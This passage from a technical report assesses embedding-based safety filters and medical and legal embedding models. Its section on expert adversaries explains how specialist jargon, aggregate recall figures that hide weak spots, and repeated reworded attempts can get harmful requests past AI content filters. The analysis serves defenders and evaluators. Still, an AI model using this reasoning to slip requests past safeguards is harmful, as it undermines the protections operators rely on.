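Adding the first pair gives m + l + d + w > 2t, and adding the second gives m + l + d + w < 2t, which can't both be true. A more flexible classifier could learn the combinations, but it would need examples for each drug. Logistic regression would succeed only if the embedding already encoded something closer to "wrong interval for this drug".

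If the embedding doesn't record it, developers would have to retrain the embedding model. Adeola did this for changed facts, using the false near-copies as hard negatives. The faithful rewrite was closer to the original than the false near-copy in 0.42% of cases before retraining and 29.37% afterwards, so the model still failed in most cases. Retraining also made the embeddings less useful to a classifier. On a different test, logistic regression used pairs of embeddings to classify whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. Its accuracy fell from 87% before retraining to 70% afterwards.

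## What expertise gives an adversary

A doctor or lawyer who wants help with something harmful may get past a safety filter more easily than a layperson would. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Filters catch less harm when it comes in specialist language.
2. An expert knows that language.
3. An expert can tell whether the model's answer is correct and usable.
4. So an expert gets more harm past a filter than its average test score predicts.

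An expert can fool the filter without trying to. A doctor who asks for help with billing fraud, for example, will probably use clinical and billing terms out of habit.

The evidence that filters are weaker on specialist language is mixed. Llama Guard 3 was worse at detecting specialist harm than general harm, but WildGuard was not.

### How an average hides a weak spot

Suppose 99% of the harmful texts in a test are general, and the filter catches 96.5% of them. The other 1% are specialist, and it catches 40% of those. Its overall recall is:

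0.99 × 96.5% + 0.01 × 40% = 95.9%

This overall recall of 95.9% happens to equal Reflex-Guard's best reported recall. A hospital that saw this figure would expect the filter to miss about one harmful text in 24. But an expert who wrote only in specialist language would get through three times in five, because the filter catches only 40% of specialist texts. If the developers raised that to 90%, overall recall would rise by only half a point.

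An adversary can also try again. If the filter had an independent 40% chance of catching each attempt, at least one of three attempts would get through 94% of the time. With a 96.5% chance of catching each attempt, that would fall to 10%. Real attempts are not independent, because rewordings of one request tend to have similar embeddings. An operator can also suspend an account after several blocked requests.

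Overall scores also hide weak performance in medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups of cases. The weak groups tended to be those that were rare, badly labelled or only subtly different from other cases, or that contained misleading cues. Specialist harm is also often rare and subtle, and its labels are doubtful when no doctor or lawyer has checked them.

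One remedy is to have experts list the important groups in advance and test each one separately. This takes more examples than an ordinary test set contains. If 1% of Reflex-Guard's 2,568 harmful test prompts were specialist, that would be about 26 prompts. A filter that caught 10 of the 26 could have a true recall between about 22% and 57%.

Another remedy is to search automatically for unlabelled groups on which a model performs poorly, as *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) does with medical data. But a search that used a harm filter's own embeddings would probably put the daily and weekly methotrexate orders in the same group and miss the problem.

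### Jargon and euphemism

People invent or borrow euphemisms to hide what they mean, whereas professionals use jargon to do their work. Once moderators discover a euphemism, they can add it to a list of banned words. Jargon is even easier to list, since it is in textbooks and encyclopedias, but banning it would also block legitimate work. For example, "upcoding" appears in requests for help with billing fraud, but also in compliance training, audits and questions from a nurse who suspects a colleague.

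Anthropic has already had to make this trade-off in biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Toxicologists with honest questions are therefore still blocked.

Blocking a euphemism can also block harmless text if the word has an everyday meaning. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026), only 28 of 5,895 tweets containing "smack", a slang word for heroin, were about opioids, so a filter that blocked the word would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

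Banning a term also leads people to invent replacements. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, a systematic review, reports that after Instagram blocked searches for a self-harm hashtag, ambiguous substitutes appeared, and the number of search results for each grew substantially over 150 days. Coded language about eating disorders also changes quickly, according to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026).

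The two kinds of language aren't always clearly distinct. *Radicalized by Thinness* (2023) suggests that self-harm communities on Twitter may use euphemisms to avoid moderation or to create an insider language. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) identified 10 moderation-evading hashtags among 612 TikTok hashtags related to eating disorders and health, and all 10 were in the recovery community. Blocking them could cut off people looking for help.

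Professional vocabulary is much more stable than slang, which helps defenders. Pharmacists won't rename methotrexate to get around a filter, so a collection of harmful clinical examples should stay useful for longer than a list of street names for drugs.

### What research on coded language shows

Research on drug slang provides the best detection figures for coded language. Carpenter's team labelled 4,062 tweets, 114 of them about opioids, and compared six published word lists with four large language models. In *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation*, Song, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested sentences from two drug forums, excluding any that contained one of 46 explicit drug names. They call every word for an abused drug "jargon", including street names and euphemisms.

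The researchers' own system, JEDIS, hides the suspicious word and classifies whether it refers to a drug mainly from the rest of the sentence. The table shows the share of drug references each approach caught.

| Approach | Tweets (Carpenter and colleagues) | Drug forums (Song and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 5–39% | 19–41% |
| JEDIS | – | 62–69% |
| General language models | 69–97% | 79% |

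The higher recall often came with more false alarms. On the tweets, four of the six word lists had higher precision than any of the language models. On the forums, more than half of the words that GPT-4o-mini flagged were not drug references.

Language models can recognize from context that a word refers to a drug, even if they have never seen it used that way. Carpenter's team replaced the slang in 80 opioid tweets and 80 other tweets with the names of Pokémon characters. The four language models still caught an average of 59% of the opioid tweets, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were opioid tweets. The best-known word list, from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, caught 10%.

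These results are probably too optimistic for professional jargon. A street name for heroin often appears near words about dealers, doses or getting high, but a request for upcoding mentions patients and invoices, just as an honest request would. Song and colleagues had this problem with prescription drugs such as Vyvanse, a stimulant for attention disorders, because many of the posts didn't contain enough information to tell medical use from abuse.

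Training only on obvious cases seems to make this worse. In another of their experiments, training JEDIS only on sentences whose context clearly indicated drugs raised its precision on one forum from 67% to 79% but lowered its recall from 62% to 28%. Training on a random sample of the same size left recall at 62%, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the drop. An embedding filter trained only on blatant harm may have the same weakness.

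A tool built to detect euphemisms can miss a plain clinical word. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021) describes a method that predicts which words would fit in a drug-related sentence. When Song and colleagues retested the method, it found many euphemisms but could not find "diazepam", because its language model has no single token for that word.

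The evidence for self-harm is less direct. *Digital mental health and hidden support*, a study of self-injury posts on TikTok, found that none of the posts carried the platform's sensitive-content notice, and 82.2% of their titles did not mention mental illness. Coded language may explain the missing notices, but the platform could also have seen plainly worded posts and left them unmarked.

### Vocabulary without expertise

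An adversary may not need to be an expert, because language models can supply professional vocabulary to anyone. GPT-4o, for example, wrote the specialist prompts in ExpGuard's test, and existing guardrails missed many of them.

Criminals already use models this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, probably based in Cambodia, that posed as at least six law firms and offered to recover money for fraud victims. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, but they also sometimes asked it for replies in the style of a lawyer and used it to make fake bar-association cards. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodia-based scam operation, which impersonated law enforcement.

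The fake lawyers are a poor fit for the argument about jargon. They could write their requests in plain language, with the professional wording appearing only in the model's answer. A real lawyer might also ask for help with the tone of a letter, so the request was harmful because of who sent it, and better legal vocabulary would not help a filter detect this.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes a broader claim about hacking: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." So a hospital or law firm should not assume that only its own professionals could write a request in specialist language.

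### Knowing whether the answer is right

Experts may keep a larger advantage in judging answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered difficult biology questions, some with language models and others with only the internet. Access to the models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no language models.

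But the novices judged their own answers poorly. When those with language models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Someone who relied on such an answer to plan a crime would take a large risk. An expert would presumably judge better, although Zhang and colleagues warn that even experts can no longer reliably evaluate what these models produce.

Safeguards seem to have done little to stop the novices. Of those with language models, 89.6% gave no sign in their written comments of difficulty with the safeguards, though some may have been refused without mentioning it. The models date from 2025, and their safeguards may have been looser than current ones.

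Correct text may still not be enough to carry out a harmful plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without language models. Only 4 of the 77 with models completed the core steps for producing a virus, as did 5 of the 76 with only the internet. So few succeeded that the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction, but most novices clearly did not become competent at laboratory work by using the models.

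Hands-on skill matters much less for a forged legal letter or a false therapy note than for laboratory work, because the harm comes from the text itself. A novice may therefore gain more from a model's help in law or medical billing than in a laboratory.

### How much help an expert needs

An expert may already know everything the filter is meant to keep from them. A pharmacist doesn't need a chatbot to find out which dose of a drug is lethal, so a filter that lets their question through adds little danger. Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for the harm someone can do with AI beyond what they could do without it, and considers speed, scale and depth.

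Experts probably benefit from a model mostly through speed and scale. A clinic owner who bills for therapy sessions that never took place needs a plausible note for each one. The owner could write them by hand, but a model could produce hundreds in an afternoon. People with partial training, such as a billing clerk or a medical student, may gain the most new ability, because they know enough to ask a precise question and check the answer but not enough to manage alone.

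The model behind the filter may also refuse harmful requests. Suppose 60% of an expert's harmful requests get past the filter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of requests on MedHarm, and at that rate about 1% of the expert's original requests would succeed. The medically tuned UltraMedical gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and at that rate about 37% would succeed. These estimates assume that the filter and the model make unrelated mistakes, but the MedHarm results suggest that their decisions often overlap.

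### Evidence of real misuse

If US prosecutors are right, many professionals commit serious offences in their own field. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026) reports that 90 of the 455 defendants were doctors or other licensed medical professionals. The Justice Department's *Four Individuals Charged in Northern District of Texas with Health Care Fraud* (2025) puts the figure for the previous year's operation at 96 of 324.

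In the 2026 cases about the illegal supply of opioids and other controlled drugs, 28 of 36 defendants held licences. A licence lets its holder prescribe or dispense these drugs, which is probably more useful to a criminal than specialist vocabulary. Several of the fraud cases involve falsified medical records or therapy notes, but the 2026 announcement mentions AI only as a tool for investigators. In a $703 million Medicare case from 2025, prosecutors alleged that the defendants used AI to fake recordings of patients, The Blaze reported. A filter that screens text for clinical harm would have been little help against fake audio.

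The closest documented case of expert misuse comes from biology. *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) reports on one of the case studies Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones, so we can't tell from them how common such misuse is. They also include only misuse that Anthropic caught, so we can't tell how much it missed.

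No public case appears to show a doctor or lawyer getting harmful content past an embedding filter by writing in professional language. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the filter would have recorded such a request as harmless, and a reviewer without medical or legal training would probably have agreed.

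## Training embedding models on clinical text

Dozens of embedding models have "clinical", "bio" or "med" in their names, but many of them handle medical language worse than general-purpose models do. They are trained by predicting hidden words, matching pairs of texts, learning from medical reference works, or some combination of these. Predicting hidden words alone produces poor sentence embeddings. Researchers have tested these models almost entirely on search and matching rather than on detecting harmful content.

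### Predicting hidden words

The oldest method is to continue training a general language model, such as BERT, on medical text. The best-known example is BioBERT (2019). Its developers started with BERT, which had been trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, and trained it further on medical research abstracts from PubMed and full-text articles. This took 23 days on eight graphics processors. Two other models, both called ClinicalBERT, were trained on hospital records.

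The training hides some of the words in a text, and the model predicts them from the rest. For a hidden word w in a context c, the loss is:

loss = −log P(w | c)

Suppose the text is "Arthritis patient: methotrexate 10 mg, once a week" and the last word is hidden. The loss is 0.11 if the model gives "week" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives "week" a probability of 0.1. To keep the loss low, the model has to learn how often arthritis patients take methotrexate, which is the fact a filter would need.

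But this loss checks only the predicted word and never compares whole texts, so training doesn't push the embedding of a weekly order towards its paraphrase or away from the daily order. In *Sentence-BERT* (2019), averages of BERT's token vectors were worse for judging sentence similarity than averages from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Yet the BERT averages beat GloVe's when logistic regression used them to classify sentences, so cosine similarity was again missing information that a classifier could use.

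BioBERT's developers fine-tuned it separately for each task they tested, such as finding medical terms in a text or answering questions. They did not design it to compare sentences, so averaging its token vectors without fine-tuning and comparing the results is unreliable.

### Matching pairs of medical texts

Contrastive training solves that problem, and medical versions of it differ mainly in where the training pairs come from. In *MedCPT*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used pairs from PubMed's search logs to train one encoder for queries and another for articles. MedEmbed, a family of models for medical search, was trained on PubMed texts with hard negatives.

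The recipe for MedTE is the easiest to follow in detail. Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine*, started from GTE-Base, a general-purpose model that had already had contrastive training. They collected about 2.03 million pairs from medical sources, including:

- the title of a PubMed article and the first sentence of its abstract (572,300 pairs)
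- the title of a clinical trial and its detailed description (378,800)
- a hospital patient's main complaint and the history of the illness (311,400)
- an exam question and the explanation of its answer (156,300)

Each training step applied the InfoNCE loss to 1,024 pairs, which gave every text 1,023 negatives. All the pairs in a step came from the same source, so the model couldn't rule out a negative just because it read like a journal abstract rather than a hospital note. The team ran 8,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They also tried training on word prediction first, but this made training longer and improved nothing.

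Medical training pairs of this kind have the same weakness as general ones, because the model can usually match the texts by topic alone. "Methotrexate" appears far more often in them than in general training data, but the model rarely needs the dosing interval to find the right match.

### Learning from medical reference works

An ontology is a structured catalogue of concepts, with their names, definitions and links to one another. The model SapBERT uses an ontology to learn to place different names for the same concept close together. Remy, Demuynck and Demeester (2022), in *BioLORD*, argued that this isn't enough, because medical names don't always describe the concepts they refer to. For example, you can't tell from the name "Wilson's disease" that the patient's body accumulates copper. They therefore trained their model to place each name close to its definition and to short descriptions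 built from the ontology's links.

Intensive training on names and definitions made the first BioLORD worse at judging similarity between ordinary sentences, according to *A natural language processing approach to support biomedical data harmonization*. The 2023 version added a second stage that teaches the original model to reproduce what the specialised one has learned, and a third stage that averages model weights.

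A newer method, *BioHiCL* (2026), starts from general BGE models and uses the subject headings that PubMed attaches to articles. It trains the models on 80,000 abstracts, each with about 13 headings, so that two abstracts get more similar embeddings the more their headings overlap in the subject hierarchy. An article on weekly methotrexate and one on daily methotrexate could easily have the same headings. Training on BioLORD's definitions might better help a model distinguish them, but only if the definition of methotrexate mentions how often people take it.

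### How the three kinds compare

Khodadad and colleagues also built MedTEB, a benchmark with 51 medical tasks, and tested 17 models on it. Fifteen tasks involve classifying texts, and the other 36 are split equally among grouping texts by subject, deciding whether two texts match, and searching. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Training | Classification (F1) | Search (nDCG@10) | Average over all tasks |
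|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedTE | medical pairs | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.578 |
| MedEmbed-base | medical pairs | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.539 |
| GTE-Base | general pairs | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.529 |
| BGE-base | general pairs | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.516 |
| BERT-base | general word prediction | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.362 |
| Bio-ClinicalBERT | medical word prediction | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.349 |

Bio-ClinicalBERT, one of the two ClinicalBERTs, did no better than plain BERT. It was nearly useless for search but not as far behind at classification, where a logistic regression is trained on the embeddings. This difference fits the Sentence-BERT result.

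MedTE was built from GTE-Base, so its 0.049 lead over that model is the fairest measure of what training on medical pairs adds. MedTE scored higher than GTE-Base on hospital records (0.61 versus 0.53) and clinical trials (0.81 versus 0.72), but lower on PubMed abstracts (0.87 versus 0.90) and medical preprints (0.74 versus 0.78). This may be because general training collections already contain plenty of research abstracts but few hospital notes, which privacy rules keep off the web.

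The team removed the benchmark's texts from the training data, but most of the benchmark still comes from the same sources as that data. For instance, MedTE was trained on notes from the same hospital as some of the test notes, so its lead on those may not carry over to notes from other hospitals.

Two of the sources are collections of medical exam questions, where a model must match each question with its correct answer. Every model scored an F1 of 0.39 on both, except MedTE, which reached 0.45 on one of them. If one option in four is correct, labeling every option correct would give an F1 of 0.40, so the models probably did little better than that. A filter for wrong medical advice would need to tell correct answers from wrong ones, and training on medical pairs seems to have improved this ability very little.

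### A model for one specialty

Young and Matthews (2025), in *CardioEmbed*, trained a model on cardiology alone. They cut seven textbooks into about 150,000 sentences and had two language models paraphrase them. Then they trained Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large general-purpose model, to match each sentence with its paraphrase. The test used 6,259 pairs held back from the same books and counted how often a model ranked the right match first:

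- CardioEmbed: 99.60%
- Qwen3-Embedding-8B, before the cardiology training: 93.83%
- GTE-Base: 92.28%
- MedEmbed-base: 91.58%
- MedTE: 83.66%

Young and Matthews emphasise that CardioEmbed beat MedTE by 15.94 percentage points. But the untuned Qwen3 model was already 10.17 points ahead of MedTE, so the cardiology training accounts for only 5.77 of those points. That is still a big improvement, since it cut errors from about 386 to 25.

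The test suited CardioEmbed unusually well, though. The test sentences came from the books it was trained on, and if the same two language models wrote the test paraphrases, its training data also contained their style of rewording. It also didn't have to learn fine distinctions. Young and Matthews picked their "hard" negatives at random from distant parts of the text, so most were presumably about something else, and a model could reach 99.60% without being able to tell a correct dose from a dangerous one.

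CardioEmbed did much worse outside cardiology. It scored 0.20 out of 1 on NFCorpus, a search test on health and nutrition, and 0.61 on a test of finding evidence for scientific claims. The table of these results omits the untuned Qwen3 model, so it's unclear how much of the weakness came from the cardiology training.

MedTE's result is more surprising because, after further medical training, it scored 8.6 points below GTE-Base, its starting model, on medical text. The type of task can't be the whole reason, since MedTE beat GTE-Base by 0.74 to 0.69 on paraphrase identification in MedTEB. A more likely reason is that MedTE's training sources didn't include textbooks, and that it lost some of GTE-Base's general ability while adapting to hospital notes and trial records. Nobody has tested this directly.

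### Keyword search and changing documents

Before choosing any embedding model for search, a hospital should compare it with BM25, a method from the 1990s that has no neural network and no training. BM25 scores a document d by adding up the contributions of the query words it contains:

score = Σ IDF(w) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b × length of d / average length))

Here f is how many times the word w appears in d, and IDF(w) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The constant k₁ limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and b adjusts for long documents. A standard version of the weight is log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents and n is the number containing the word. In a collection of 500 documents, a drug name found in two gets a weight of 5.3, and a common word found in 200 gets 0.4. With k₁ = 1.5 and a document of average length, the drug name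 adds 5.3 points to the score if it appears once and 7.6 if it appears twice.

*Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Mikkelsen, 2026) is a larger study than the one on whitening. It compared ten embedding models, two of them also in a second setup, with BM25 on three collections of 500 documents. Varying the query format and how documents were split gave 294 test conditions. The table shows results for short keyword queries on whole documents, scored as in the whitening study, where 1 is a perfect result.

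| Method | Training | Medical transcriptions | Published case reports | Synthetic notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic | general pairs | 0.768 | 0.460 | 0.288 |
| BGE-base | general pairs | 0.759 | 0.459 | 0.253 |
| BM25 | none | 0.694 | 0.881 | 0.266 |
| MedCPT | medical pairs | 0.624 | 0.569 | 0.212 |
| BioLORD | medical ontology | 0.581 | 0.225 | 0.162 |
| Phi-3-mini | general word prediction | 0.175 | 0.140 | 0.031 |
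| BioBERT | medical word prediction | 0.165 | 0.148 | 0.040 |
| ClinicalBERT | medical word prediction | 0.129 | 0.046 | 0.014 |

BioBERT and ClinicalBERT performed far worse than the general-purpose embedding models. Their embeddings are too close together to be useful for search. Phi-3-mini, a much larger general language model that also lacks contrastive training, performed far worse too, so these results don't show that training on medical text does harm.

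Nomic performed best on transcriptions and BM25 on case reports, so a hospital's choice of method would depend on which type of document it tested. MedCPT was the best embedding model on case reports but mediocre on transcriptions, probably because the case reports came from the medical literature that PubMed users search. Overall, the choice of model explained 41% of the variation in scores, the type of document 25%, and the form of the query 19%.

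When Mikkelsen used full sentences as queries, BioLORD's score on case reports rose from 0.225 to 0.884, and BM25 reached 0.999. These sentences were the opening lines of the target documents, which makes the task very easy for a method like BM25 that matches words. Mikkelsen therefore had GPT-4o extract basic facts, such as the diagnosis, from some of the documents and write new queries from those facts alone. BM25 still scored 0.980 on the case reports, and the ranking of the methods stayed broadly the same.

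*When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a search benchmark for clinical questions that guidelines don't cover, had a similar outcome. BM25 scored 67.3 out of 100, higher than every embedding model except BGE-large, which scored 75.9. At all three model sizes, MedEmbed scored 5.6 to 10.8 points lower than BGE, although MedEmbed-base had beaten BGE-base on MedTEB. MedCPT scored 34.8. The results list only its query encoder, and if the test also used that encoder for the documents, the comparison was unfair to MedCPT.

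BM25 works well for search, but it isn't a good substitute for an embedding filter. It easily finds a rare drug name, but the name "methotrexate" appears in both the daily and weekly orders, so it can't distinguish them. BM25 also gives a score of zero to a paraphrase that shares no words with the query.

### Disease codes and the case against clinical models

Much of the belief that general models beat clinical ones comes from a 2024 experiment in *Generalist Embedding Models Are Better at Short-Context Clinical Semantic Search*. Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues took 100 codes from ICD-10-CM, the catalogue of diagnosis codes that US hospitals use for billing, and had ChatGPT reword each description ten times. One rewording changed "Heart failure" to "Heart deterioration". They then checked how often each of 19 models matched the new wording to the right code.

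| Model | Training text | Trained to match sentences? | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jina v2 | general | yes | 84.0% |
| S-PubMedBERT | medical, then general | yes | 78.1% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | general | yes | 76.2% |
| ClinicalBERT | medical | no | 64.4% |
| BERT-base | general | no | 52.1% |
| BioBERT | medical | no | 50.5% |
| PubMedBERT | medical | no | 48.9% |

In a study by Excoffier and colleagues, the best general model beat the best clinical one by almost 20 points. They suggest that the clinical models had too little varied text to learn ordinary language well. But none of the nine models they counted as clinical was a sentence-embedding model, so the study mostly compared models with sentence training to models without it. Among the models without it, ClinicalBERT did best.

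PubMedBERT and S-PubMedBERT provide a much cleaner comparison because S-PubMedBERT is PubMedBERT with added sentence training on general web-search data. That training raised its score by 29 points. The team counted S-PubMedBERT as a general model. Counting it as clinical would have shrunk the gap between general and clinical models to about 6 points.

Later studies often repeat the uneven comparison. In *A Scalable Framework for Benchmarking Embedding Models for Semantic Medical Tasks*, Soffer, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) tested 30 models, partly on real hospital records. Bio-ClinicalBERT came last, but they had included it only as a baseline, knowing it lacked training for the task. In *On embedding-based automatic mapping of clinical classification system*, Purja Pun, Obst and colleagues (2026) matched codes between versions of the ICD and found that the general all-mpnet model did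 much better than ClinicalBERT, Bio-ClinicalBERT and a similar model, UMLSBert.

Newer general models can also outperform a properly trained medical one, but by a smaller margin. *Phecoder* (Bennett, Tomasi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on searching 67,632 diagnosis codes for those belonging to a given disease. The general model Qwen3-Embedding-4B typically found 86% of the right codes in its top 100 results, and the medical model BioLORD found 81%. Qwen3 has about 4 billion parameters and BioLORD about 110 million, so BioLORD might still be the better choice for a small hospital server. Combining the models' scores raised the figure to 89%, which suggests that they make somewhat different mistakes.

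Choosing the exact code for a disease is harder than finding related codes. Rey-Blanco and Cruz (2026), in *Small data but Specific*, tested this task on Spanish clinical text, where neighbouring codes may differ only in the side of the body or the species of bacteria. BM25 found the exact code slightly more often than the general and biomedical embedding models they compared, though those models were trained mostly on English.

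Rey-Blanco and Cruz then trained a Spanish biomedical model for the task, using 19,502 examples written by a language model. The trained model's first choice was in the right disease category 62% of the time but was the exact code only 36% of the time. The training data included hard negatives, but they trained this model only on matching pairs, using the other examples in each batch as negatives.

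A second model processed the description and each candidate code together and reordered the list. It was trained on hard negatives from similar codes, and it raised exact matches from 60% to 78% on a separate set of disease mentions. This is evidence that a model can learn the fine distinctions, but it doesn't show that a single embedding can represent them, because the second model compares the two texts word by word and produces no embedding.

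### Where medical training helps most

Medical models do best on short names and abbreviations. Cronin, Wiper and colleagues (2026), in *ArcMAP*, matched the names that five British hospitals used for drugs and laboratory tests to standard lists. Without further training, the medical model BioLORD chose the right entry for 92.9% of drug names and 37.0% of laboratory tests. Two newer general models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma families, were right for 72–86% of drugs and 12–24% of tests. The comparison left out models with more than a billion parameters, so it did not test the large Qwen3 models that did well elsewhere.

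Other work on standard medical terms has found similar results. *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents* reports that SapBERT was the best of several models at finding concepts in a large medical ontology, and *Transfer Learning for FHIR Questionnaire Terminology Binding* (2026) found BioLORD well suited to laboratory codes. Both models learned from ontologies, so the task closely resembles their training. However, *Large language models as medical code selectors* reports that a general OpenAI embedding model came first on most measures for primary-care codes and Brazilian Portuguese queries.

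Being good at matching names may even make a model less useful as a safety filter. In Cronin and colleagues' data, "methotrexate tablets" and "methotrexate intrathecal", an injection into the fluid around the spinal cord, both belong to the standard entry "Methotrexate". A model is scored as correct for treating the two as the same drug, which they are, but a safety filter might have to detect that someone has ordered the wrong route.

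Training on the hospitals' own laboratory-test names mattered more than the choice of model. After training on about 2,000 of these names from the five hospitals, all six models, general and medical, got between 89% and 93% right. When tested on a hospital left out of training, the medical models' average fell to 73–75% and the general models' to 66–69%, so medical training kept a modest advantage on unfamiliar text. BioLORD's results ranged from 96% at one left-out hospital to 59% at another with hundreds of names to match.

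### Why the studies disagree

The most informative comparisons test the same model before and after medical training, so differences in model size and age don't affect the results.

| Model before and after | Test text | Before | After | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Base → MedTE | mostly the same sources as the training text | 0.529 | 0.578 | MedTE's developers |
| GTE-Base → MedTE | cardiology textbooks, not in its training | 92.3% | 83.7% | CardioEmbed's developers |
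| Qwen3-8B → CardioEmbed | the same textbooks as the training text | 93.8% | 99.6% | CardioEmbed's developers |
| BioLORD → tuned BioLORD | laboratory tests, same hospitals | 37.0% | 91.6% | ArcMAP's developers |
| BioLORD → tuned BioLORD | laboratory tests, new hospital | 37.0% | 73.5% | ArcMAP's developers |

Every large gain was on text similar to the training text, and the only loss was on text unlike it. The new-hospital result falls in between, since hospitals name some things the same way. Knowing that a model was trained on "medical" text isn't enough to predict these results, because hospital notes, textbooks, research abstracts and laboratory codes differ so much that a model trained on one may gain nothing on another.

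Size and age explain many of the remaining contradictions. In *When Cases Get Rare*, going from the smallest BGE model to the largest added 17 points, more than the gap between BGE and MedEmbed at any size. In the cardiology test, an untuned Qwen3 model from 2025 beat both older medical models. Mikkelsen's study left out embedding models from 2024 and 2025, so its ranking of general and medical models may already be out of date. But size doesn't guarantee a good result. E5-Mistral, with seven billion parameters, scored 0.062 on Mikkelsen's transcriptions when its embedding was extracted by the recommended method, and 0.344 when Mikkelsen averaged its token embeddings instead.

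Developers who test their own models also choose the test, often from data they already have, which favours the new model even without any dishonesty. That advantage can quickly disappear when someone else chooses the text, as it did for MedTE. The same caution applies to *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026), which reports that even advanced general models do poorly on a new Chinese medical benchmark and also introduces specialised models. Neither Mikkelsen nor Excoffier's team had a new embedding model to promote. Both found that general models performed better, but neither tested a recent medical model trained on pairs, such as MedTE.

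## Training embedding models on legal text

Legal language is hard for an embedding model partly because much of it looks like ordinary English. In contract law, for example, "consideration" is what each side gives in return for the other's promise. Some terms also change meaning from place to place. The Supreme Court is the highest court in most US states but a trial court in New York.

Legal documents are also long. *LEMUR* (Baba Ahmadi, Strich and colleagues, 2026) collects the European Union's environmental laws, which average about 7,800 tokens, but one of the embedding models it tests accepts only 512 tokens.

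The outcome may also depend on an exception. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares how eight language models formalised an EU rule on categorising biometric data. Four read an exception as covering any use by law enforcement, while the other four also required the data to have been lawfully acquired. Definitions cause similar problems. A lease might ban "animals" on page 20 but define the word on page 2 to exclude assistance dogs. If a filter embeds each page separately, the embedding of page 20 won't reflect the definition.

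Training on legal text could plausibly teach a model legal vocabulary, but it is less likely to help with definitions, which differ from one document to the next. As in medicine, researchers have tested legal embedding models almost entirely on search.

### The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark

*The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (Butler, Butler and Malec, 2025) offers the broadest comparison, with ten datasets from six jurisdictions: the US, the UK, the EU, Australia, Ireland and Singapore. In one dataset, a model must find the law relevant to a US bar-exam question. In others, it must match an act to its official long title, or the facts of a privacy case to the ruling.

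The table shows eight of the 21 models, scored by nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rank | Model | Court decisions | Contracts | Regulation | Average over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kanon 2 Embedder (legal) | 82.96 | 84.67 | 91.48 | 86.03 |
| 2 | Voyage 3 Large | 82.33 | 86.05 | 89.87 | 85.71 |
| 4 | Qwen3 Embedding 8B (general) | 78.49 | 82.88 | 88.99 | 82.96 |
| 7 | Gemini Embedding (general) | 75.49 | 77.88 | 91.13 | 80.90 |
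| 8 | Voyage Law 2 (legal) | 78.55 | 81.65 | 79.07 | 79.63 |
| 9 | OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large (general) | 75.24 | 79.70 | 83.00 | 78.91 |
| 11 | Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B (general) | 72.37 | 76.61 | 84.01 | 77.13 |
| 18 | BGE-M3 (general) | 59.00 | 73.04 | 79.75 | 69.44 |

Kanon 2 leads Qwen3 8B by about three points. Its lead over Voyage 3 Large is only 0.32 points, which is too small to mean much when some datasets have fewer than 100 queries. Voyage 3 Large is hard to classify because it is a general-purpose commercial model, but Butler and colleagues say its developer optimised it in some way for law. Their conclusion that legal adaptation is associated with high scores depends partly on how they classify the Voyage models.

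Neither strong results on general text nor a "legal" label guarantees that a model will do well on legal text. Gemini Embedding ranked first on the standard general benchmark at the time but seventh here. Voyage Law 2, a legal model, ranked fourth of the 21 models on court decisions but last on regulation.

All three authors work for Isaacus, which sells Kanon 2 and advertises the model's rank on this benchmark. The data are public, so others can check the scores, but the company chose the tasks. Butler and colleagues point out that Voyage, Jina and Google may train on text that customers send them. That text could include test questions, which might bias the results in favor of those companies' models.

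### Kanon 2 on two later tests

Two later studies compared Kanon 2 with the same Google model, Gemini Embedding 001, and got opposite results.

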